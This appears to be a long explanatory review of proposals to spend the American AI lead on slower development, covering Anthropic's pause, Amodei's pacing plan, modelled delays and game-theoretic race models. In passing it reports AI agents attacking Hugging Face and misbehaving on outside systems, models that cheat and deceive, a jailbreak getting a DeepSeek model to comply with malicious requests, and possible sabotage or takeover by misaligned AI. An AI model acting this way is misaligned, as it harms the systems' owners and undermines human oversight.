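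Others doubt that the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its chips to post-training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, since the company has not published its training schedule. Another commenter answered that an employee would probably expose a false pause. The staff transfers are also hard to explain as part of a normal cycle, because a company that only wanted to look careful would have little reason to take its senior researchers off model-building.

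METR's estimate helps show the relative size of the sacrifice. If a company improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago, losing six weeks means losing twelve weeks of progress at the old rate. But if the faster pace lasts for a year, the company will still make about two years of progress at the old rate, minus those twelve weeks.

The opposite objection is that American restraint helps China, which follows from the AI Action Plan's premise that the United States must win. Amodei partly agrees, rejecting a complete stop because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The objection is weak against a six-week delay, which would leave at least four and a half months of even a six-month lead. It also leaves out that Chinese developers learn from American models, and they cannot distil a model that Anthropic has not trained or released.

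Four pauses of six weeks each would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed and the controls did not slow them further.

The purpose of Anthropic's delay also matters to the China objection, because the security work could help prevent a theft of the next model's weights. Such a theft would erase the whole model gap, while the delay shortens it by about a month and a half. Counting only lead time and not any gain in alignment, the delay would be worth it if the security work cut the chance of theft by at least about 12 percentage points for a 12-month lead, or 25 points for a six-month lead. Nobody outside the company can say whether six weeks of work achieves that.

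## Proposals to spend the AI lead on slower development

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided alone how much time to give up, and neither gave up much. Over the same months, executives, research groups and bloggers published plans to use far more of the American lead. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work would take and whether the United States could finish it before China caught up.

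### Lengthening the lead first

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic called for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It asked the American government to close the gaps that let Chinese companies smuggle chips or rent them abroad, to deter distillation, and to help other countries build on American AI. The government has done some of this. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to bring rented chips under the export rules. The Senate had not passed the bill by May, but the Commerce Department's November rule now covers the larger data centres.

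The paper describes a scenario for 2028 in which American companies release models that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030, and democratic governments use the interval to write rules for AI and repair their own computer networks. In a small example of such repairs, the developers of the Firefox browser used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with an equal model could have found many of the same flaws.

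Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race makes everyone careless, because companies in both countries would release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The paper adds that Chinese developers currently take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. On this view, an American lead has some safety value even if the Americans do not slow down, because it keeps less careful developers from taking the lead.

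That is a reason to have a lead, but the paper does not recommend slowing American development. In its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, while a country using its lead to develop AI more cautiously would see it shrink or hold steady. A longer lead over China would also do little to reduce the competitive pressure among American companies.

### What an extra year would be for

Four months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed using some of the lead. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do cheat, deceive and attack computer systems, so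 researchers can now study those faults. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The delay would also give the public time to decide how it wants companies to use the technology.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. He says it has drastically sped up progress since the summer. The other is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

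His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help to deal with antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states, to the extent they could verify it. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the essay the day it appeared. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had spoken against slowing down.

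In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing in general. The government could block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both conditions.

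The speed limit is the most specific of the five. A company that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Each new model speeds up research, so each successor arrives sooner than the last. The wait would interrupt that loop once per generation. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a trial version of this limit.

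In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that AI companies should design such limits. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A limit that preserved the current ranking would favor the leading company. Embedded evaluators and a law would partly answer this objection by taking some decisions away from the companies. The government has also shown that it can act quickly. In June 2026, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, though the order did not stop research.

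### How much delay the proposals would cause

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, has tested several of these measures in its model of AI progress, which simulates how quickly AI takes over the work of AI research and how much that speeds up the next generation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports the modeled delay to an AI system that can do AI research as well as the best people, and to AI that can do nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

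Larsen and Dean (2026), two of Lifland's colleagues, prefer a limit on compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose requiring companies to publish how they divide their chips, having an independent auditor check the figures, and capping the share used for capability research at 15 percent. That share is 64 percent in their sample disclosure, so the cap would cut it by more than three quarters. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan and Parrack assume, the company's research would run at about half its former speed. The company would give most of the freed chips to paying customers and some to safety work.

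| Measure | Modelled delay | To what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland |
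| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | AI that does nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capability research, from January 2027 | About 1 year | Rapid self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

According to the first row, Anthropic's six-week delay would set progress back by only a few days, because experiments continue while the large training run waits. Lifland thinks the model understates the effect slightly. Waiting periods also delay progress by less than their length, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler estimate of the delay from Anthropic's 14-day rule. He assumed six more generations before humans lose control and no progress during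 each wait, which gives 84 days. He called that inadequate, and Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half as long.

These numbers all come from one group's model, and Lifland says the uncertainty is wide. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the exact delays. The group also wants AI development to slow down, but that gives it no obvious reason to understate what a waiting period achieves. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. Amodei could answer that an agency could lengthen the wait and that his fifth principle would add further limits, but he has not quantified either.

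### Whether the compute lead could pay for it

Parrack assumes that pacing AI development is good for safety and asks how much it would weaken the United States in its rivalry with China. He defines pacing as running AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to supply AI to users. He concludes that the United States can accept the setback because its main advantage is its lead of several years in compute, rather than its lead of a few months in models.

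Sprinting also loses time, he notes. Failed training runs, two pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks or months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. A steadier pace might have avoided some of that. The chip advantage is also useful outside research. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and China put half of its unit into research, an American developer could match that research with half a unit. That would leave 8.5 American units for running AI systems, 17 times China's 0.5.

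The 17-fold figure counts research by only one American developer. If four companies each matched China's research separately, they would together use two units, and the ratio would fall to 14. That would still be a very large advantage in the number of AI systems at work in the economy and the armed forces.

Parrack's figures for research speed allow a rough calculation that he does not make himself. He estimates that a leading American developer has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Suppose the American lead is eight months, within the range of six to nine that Dan Wang gave in Freedom Frequency, and some dangerous capability lies 12 months of Chinese-speed progress beyond the best American model. The Chinese developer would need eight months to match that model and 12 more to reach the capability, or 20 months in total.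 The American developer, at full speed, would need 12 ÷ 1.9, or about 6.3 months. It could therefore add up to 13.7 months of safety work and still reach the capability no later than the Chinese developer.

If the lead is L months, the danger is D months away at the rival's speed, and the leader works s times as fast as the rival, the time available is L + D × (1 − 1/s) months.

| Case | Rival arrives after | Leader could arrive after | Time the leader can spend |
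|---|---|---|---|
| 8-month lead, 1.9 times the speed | 20 months | 6.3 months | 13.7 months |
| Lead lost to theft, 1.9 times the speed | 12 months | 6.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 8-month lead, equal speed | 20 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Lead lost to theft, equal speed | 12 months | 12 months | None |

The estimate that the danger is 12 months away at Chinese speed is a guess, but it is consistent with Amodei's warning. At 1.9 times that speed, the leader would reach it in about six months, the shorter end of his estimate for when a group of agents could take over much of the internet. If the danger were only three months away at Chinese speed, the margin in the first case would be 9.4 months instead of 13.7, because the leader would have less time to extend its lead.

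The third row best matches what has happened so far. At 1.9 times the Chinese speed, the model gap would widen by almost 11 months every year, but it has not widened since 2023. Unless the controls and the new defences against distillation start to widen it, eight months is a better planning figure than 13.7 months.

Arriving at the same time as the rival would also use up the whole lead, and no government knows its rival's position exactly. Keeping three months in reserve would reduce the four results to 10.7, 2.7, 5 and 0 months. China could also improve its position by pooling its compute, a possibility Parrack considers. If four American companies divided the nine units equally and faced a single Chinese project with one unit, each company would have 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project and work about 1.5 times as fast. The first case would then yield 12 months.

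By this calculation, a 60-day legal waiting period that delayed superintelligence by about four months would fit within the available time in every case except the last. The 15 percent cap, which would cause a delay of about a year, would fit only if the Americans kept both their lead and most of their advantage in speed. Amodei's delay of a year or two would fit only at the lower end of that range.

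These comparisons treat China's pace as fixed. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The group reflected the same idea when it earlier estimated that the rival would take a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. If this argument is right, the table understates the time available.

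### A deal with China, and the lead as a fallback

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, rather than a year or two. The American lead is much shorter than that, so China would have to slow down as well. His group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince Beijing that Washington is serious. American diplomats would then press for an agreement such as Plan A, the group's own proposal, or Plan S, a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence.

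The lead would be used only if Beijing refused and seemed determined to race. In that case, which the group calls Plan B, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government tried to slow China down. Chip controls would matter most here, because each month they delayed China would give American companies another month to proceed cautiously.

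Lifland and colleagues had already suggested how Washington could begin at home. They published their ideas in August, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop ways of pacing. They offered four options, from the simplest to the hardest:

- a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers;
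- minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company must publish;
- a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only after it has been finished for some time, perhaps nine months;
- a cap on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, which independent assessors would enforce.

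The second option would leave 5 percent of compute for everything else. Publication is meant to stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, since rivals could read the results. The nine-month rule is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. It would also delay when a badly aligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

In principle the group likes the fourth option best, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods. But it now prefers to limit compute, because auditors can count chips, while assessors cannot yet measure a model's risk well enough to avoid disputes. This is one of its main disagreements with Amodei, who would rather block models whose abilities outgrow their safeguards. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block a model, because he trusts the companies' own judgement even less.

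In *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research sorted plans by how much time is available. In his scheme, the amount of caution depends on who is willing to act.

| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The American government, which makes lead time a top security priority | 1 to 3 years |
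| C | The leading company, which spends much of its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Some 10 to 30 concerned employees of a company that is not | Hardly any, with about 3 percent of the compute |

The eight-month lead in the third row of the earlier calculation falls within Plan C's range, and the 13.7-month lead in the first row falls within Plan B's. But these are leads over China, and a single company can use them only if its American rivals slow down too. Using even the eight months would therefore require the government involvement that Greenblatt reserves for Plan B. In late 2026, the conduct of American companies was somewhere between Plans C and D.

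### Whether a year or two would be enough

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks developers and the societies that govern them can make the risks "very small", though never zero, if they make the right choices. Lifland is not persuaded that researchers will know with high confidence within a year or two how to align a superintelligent system, even if AI does much of the research.

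The evidence does not settle this. Today's models give researchers plenty of failures to study, which supports Amodei's claim that time is worth more now than in 2023. But a fix that works on today's models may not work on much more capable ones that are better at hiding their faults. Gan's estimate of how long the safety work would take doubled from 17 months to 34 when one assumption changed. A limited delay could still be worthwhile if it lowers the risk somewhat, so Lifland's objection is strongest against relying on a domestic slowdown alone. Larsen and Dean, who propose a one-year delay, say it would most likely fail to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

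How the leading government should use the time depends on how long alignment takes. If it takes 18 months, the government should put nearly all the time into research. If it takes ten years, securing a treaty by the end of the first year matters more than the research done in that year.

### Copying and theft

In the second row of the calculation, theft removes the eight-month lead but not the advantage in compute, so the leader keeps 5.7 of its 13.7 months. Repeated theft also removes the advantage in speed, and the leader then has no time left to spend on slower development.

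Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, concludes that American companies should not push the frontier at all until they can withstand state hackers. In July a security start-up, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, and a government has far greater resources. Harjas argues that the theft of a system that could do AI research better than people would erase the lead when it was most valuable, leaving none to "burn on safety and alignment".

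Parrack draws the milder conclusion that pacing gives companies time to improve their security. Both arguments imply that a company planning to spend its lead should protect its weights first, because alignment research that takes a year is exposed to theft for that whole year. A better model is also more valuable to steal, so a company with weak security has a second reason to delay building one.

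Distillation is harder to stop, because a rival needs only access to the finished product. A company could keep its best model for internal use, but outsiders would then know less about what the model could do, and the company could still use it to speed up its research. Amodei's embedded evaluators would matter most in that situation.

### How the proposals look from China

Beijing did not take up Amodei's September essay, and Parekh wrote two days later that Washington had also passed. Chinese academics have studied such American proposals with some suspicion. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial interests and political considerations behind an essay on AI policy that Amodei published in June 2026. It also considers how far later American regulation exposed a gap between companies' safety claims and their interests. Another Fudan article describes Anthropic's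 idea that leading laboratories could agree to slow or pause training while alignment caught up, and notes that Anthropic attached strict limitations to it.

These scholars' views are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept. Officials have mostly stressed access to AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that a few countries and companies could monopolise the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers in China's laboratories and policy circles now worry about AI safety, but it sees little effect on what the laboratories do.

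Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety without loosening export controls. Chinese leaders could see this much as Molotov saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to preserve an American monopoly. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces today's chip controls partly to a belief that whoever first builds something like human-level AI will win permanently. If Chinese leaders think Washington holds that belief, they have little reason to think that an American slowdown is sincere or that slowing down themselves would be safe.

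Anthropic replies that talks go best from a position of strength. This has some logic, since a China short of chips has more to gain from an agreement that relaxes the controls, and Beijing has bargained over the controls before, in the 2025 deal on rare earths. The atomic case is evidence against it, because the Soviet Union refused an agreement in 1946, when the American lead was as large as it ever was. Under Lifland's proposal, the Americans would pause before negotiating. That would at least give Beijing something to observe, and auditors' reports on how companies use their compute could serve as evidence of the pause.

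A growing lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A Chinese security analyst quoted in Anthropic's paper gave a hint after the release of Mythos Preview, comparing the American side to an opponent with "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic took this as a sign that 2026 was the moment to break away, but the Franck group feared a first strike from a rival in China's position. Pacing would ease this danger if it kept the gap from widening. But a plan to reach a 24-month lead and then slow down would first pass through the years when China had most to fear.

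### The case against racing

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei has asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He finds it unclear how a few months' advantage in models becomes military domination, when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also decide wars. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

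*Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing to build AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own interests. They argue that racing raises the chance of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leaves safety researchers too little time to be effective. The winner also might not gain complete domination over the losers. In their view, cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would deliver most of the benefits of racing at a much smaller risk.

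The argument for using the lead to slow development depends heavily on whether Beijing would cooperate. A government that believes Beijing will race whatever happens could accept every point about the dangers and still prefer to build advanced AI first. Uncertainty about Beijing's intentions is a reason to test them, which a country can do most easily while it is ahead. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, starts from the same lead of six to nine months but wants Americans to overcome their fears of AI so that they can pull further ahead.

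The philosophers' argument has less force against pacing development within the lead. A country that adds a year of safety work and still arrives first avoids some of the harm they describe, though it remains in a race and its rival may not notice the restraint.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, would stop development at once. He compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whether or not competitors do. Amodei is unwilling to adopt the 60- to 90-day wait unless other companies are required to as well.

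Häggström's principle is part of a wider dispute in late November known as SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against a unilateral stop by the leading companies, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, replied to him. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

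If one company stopped, China would not immediately take the lead, because the company's American competitors would still be ahead. For the same reason, stopping would delay dangerous AI only by as much as that company had been speeding it up. The larger effect would be to make a law or treaty more likely by setting an example, though nobody has a good estimate of how much more likely.

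## Race models: when a leader chooses safety over speed

Proposals to use the American lead for caution assume that a developer with time to spare will spend it on safety. Formal models of races show when that would be in the developer's interest. In these models, each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. The models differ on whether a longer lead makes the leader more careful.

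### The precipice model

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University report published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

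A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team's victory. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows the other's capability. Capability and safety share a scale, so the follower can overcome the leader's advantage by taking fewer precautions. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower compares two payoffs:

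- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower can expect s × (1 − e).
- If it undercuts the leader, it wins with a safety level just below s − gap, which is also its expected payoff.

The follower holds back as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − gap, which means s can be no higher than gap ÷ e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it sets its safety at the smaller of 1 and gap ÷ e.

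With a capability gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it holds back or undercuts the leader on safety. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would expect 0.3 from holding back and almost 0.4 from undercutting, so it would undercut and the leader would lose the race.

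| Gap | Leader's safety at e = 0.25 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this model, the leader's level of safety rises in direct proportion to its lead, and the leader takes every precaution once the lead equals the follower's enmity. The follower's enmity is the one that matters because the follower decides whether to gamble.

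### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters more than risk-taking. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ ÷ (n + 1). For two teams with μ = 0.6 and e = 1, the average gap is 0.2 and safety is 20 percent, which agrees with the paper's formula for overall risk.

They repeated the calculation for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

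| μ | e | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. According to the paper's abstract, danger rises as teams know more, but the main text discusses an exception in the third row. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

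These figures are averages over every possible gap, and a leader that learns it is far ahead will take more care. With μ = 0.6 and e = 1, two teams that don't know the gap would both choose a safety level of 30 percent. A leader that knew it was ahead by more than 0.3 would choose a higher level, and a gap that large would occur one time in four.

### The nearest rival sets the limit

With more than two teams, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its gap over the nearest rival. Suppose American company A has a capability of 1.0, American company B has 0.9 and Chinese developer C has 0.6, and all enmities are 0.5. B would undercut A if A chose a safety level above 20 percent, so A chooses 20 percent. If export controls pushed C down to 0.3, A would still choose 20 percent.

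| Company A's safety | C at 0.6 | C at 0.3 after controls |
|---|---|---|
| A and B race each other | 20% | 20% |
| A and B follow a common rule | 80% | 100% |

Controls on China widen the American lead over China but don't change the gap between American companies. In this example, the controls add to safety only after the American companies have stopped racing each other, and the common rule adds far more than the controls do.

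Equal enmity is a strong assumption, though. An American rival might mind A's victory much less than a Chinese developer would. If B's enmity is 0.2 and C's is 1, B would tolerate 50 percent safety from A but C would tolerate only 40 percent, so C sets the limit. Controls that pushed C's capability down to 0.3 would raise A's safety to 50 percent, where B becomes the limit. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so controls could probably add little safety before domestic competition became the limit.

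### Cheaper compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, replaced fixed capabilities with compute, which developers buy and divide between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. They solved the model by computer, using illustrative numbers.

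For identical developers, the effect of cheaper compute depends on how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable, which Jensen and colleagues call θ. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, cheaper compute improves the odds of avoiding a disaster when θ is below 1 and worsens them when θ is above 1. Suppose cheaper chips lead a developer to use four times as much compute on both safety and performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 40 percent at θ = 0.5 and halve at θ = 2. Jensen and colleagues think a steep trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely.

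They also made compute cheaper for one developer only. A small price advantage can reduce safety, because it encourages the favoured developer to race harder. As the advantage becomes very large, a safe outcome becomes almost certain, because the rivals practically cannot compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on precautions. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but the model is not calibrated to real-world data, so it is unclear whether this advantage counts as small or large.

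Anthropic argues that an American lead keeps less careful developers from getting ahead. The model supports this only if the difference in care is large. Subsidising a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually lowers the risk of disaster, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more worried often raises it.

### More companies in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry that divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. As more firms share the pool, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that firms do this because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they had taken part, so they may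 as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but its effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of competitors. With few competitors, more resources can improve safety because firms have enough for both safety and speed. The researchers therefore suggest limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would favour a denial policy that left a few well-supplied companies, but not one that gave more chips to a crowded American industry.

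Economists have not settled how the number of competitors affects the danger of a race. In a model by Polborn (2025), extra competitors make everyone less reckless, and the most reckless competitor determines how much danger all of them accept. In such a race, an American lead over China would do little for safety if the most reckless company were American.

*The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that a race stops only if companies themselves bear the cost of a disaster, and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile. But a court cannot collect damages from a company that the disaster has destroyed, so this liability would have to take effect beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

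### Leaders that can wait for safety

Competitors in the models above choose once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, to anything between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research or public preparation, rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

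The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, expressed as an effective hazard. This is the constant level of risk that would cause a racing firm the same loss as the rising risk it actually faces.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

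Below the lower limit, even two firms that could trust each other would rather race. Above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, so research that speeds up alignment also makes restraint more attractive.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader uses up its whole lead. If the safety threshold is not too far behind, the leader slows or stops while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance at the threshold's speed. If the threshold is far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would cost too much profit and not remove the danger soon enough.

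In one worked example from the middle range, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and the leader is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of the follower. A firm at full speed gains 1 per unit of time. Racing on is worth 0.3448 for each unit of the leader's current profit. If the leader slows down and the follower then races past the threshold anyway, slowing is worth 0.3396, so the leader would not do it. If the follower will pace after catching up, slowing is worth about 0.370 by the same formula.

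A larger lead makes this leader less willing to slow down, because it has more to give up. This is the opposite of Armstrong's result. By the same formula, once the lead exceeds about 0.29, the leader does better by racing forever than by letting the follower catch up immediately. If the risk is above the upper limit, the leader slows down however large its lead is.

The two models also differ on information. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a firm's progress stays secret until it releases a model, it can race in private and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. In the middle range of risk, pacing can therefore survive only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. Armstrong's teams choose once, so information only shows them how much pressure they are under, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond to a breach.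 Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study that also found openness about capabilities reduces risk, unless the race is fierce and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. AI companies watch each other continuously and respond, which strengthens the case for openness and for placing evaluators inside companies that keep their best models to themselves.

### How hard rival companies push each other

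*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, taking its main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. All three start with AI that can automate software engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Each gives half its compute to capability research, the race takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint value, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

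The companies race because each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds, while every month it saves improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. A racing company accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percent, whereas the three companies acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 percent. The risk is 53 percent with two companies and 81 percent with four.

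If one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a firm's credible commitment will slow its rivals. In Gan's model, rivals do slow down, but too little for one firm's restraint to replace a rule. Audits without a speed limit also work poorly, because companies that must raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent respond by raising their research share to 75 percent.

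In Gan's model no company starts with a lead, but his formula for the prize also shows the effect of one. The last column gives how much more incentive a company with a lead has to arrive a month earlier than a company without one.

| Lead over two level rivals | Chance of winning the prize | Incentive to save another month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 100% |
| 3 months | 39% | 99% |
| 12 months | 55% | 84% |
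| 24 months | 75% | 52% |

A three-month lead, which is large among American companies, barely weakens the pressure to race, and even a two-year lead would only halve it. The exact percentages mean little because the calculation holds the rivals' arrival dates fixed and depends on a contest that Gan fitted to an assumed speed. He also found that the pressure is weaker if the danger is lower. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule saves 21 percentage points instead of 69.

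### How a country spends its lead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar model to a leading country and a follower six months behind it. He fits the model to the AI Futures Project's estimate that the follower would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped. That implies that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from methods that spread from the leader, a contribution that falls to zero as the gap closes. The leader's usable time is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u times the lead, where u is the ratio of the follower's borrowed progress to its own. At a ratio of 3.9, the usable time is twice the lead. If the follower borrowed nothing, the usable time would equal the six-month lead.

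The follower also endangers the leader. If both countries race, the modeled chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months and puts the freed compute into safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. Instead giving 5 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety lowers it to 41 percent.

A monthly ceiling on risk, which Lifland's group likes best in principle, raises global risk to 97 percent when the follower races. A rule that makes companies use older models for research raises it to 87 percent. Both measures reduce risk if there is no rival. But they slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives a rival time to catch up and add its own danger. A country with a lead therefore has to use it early.

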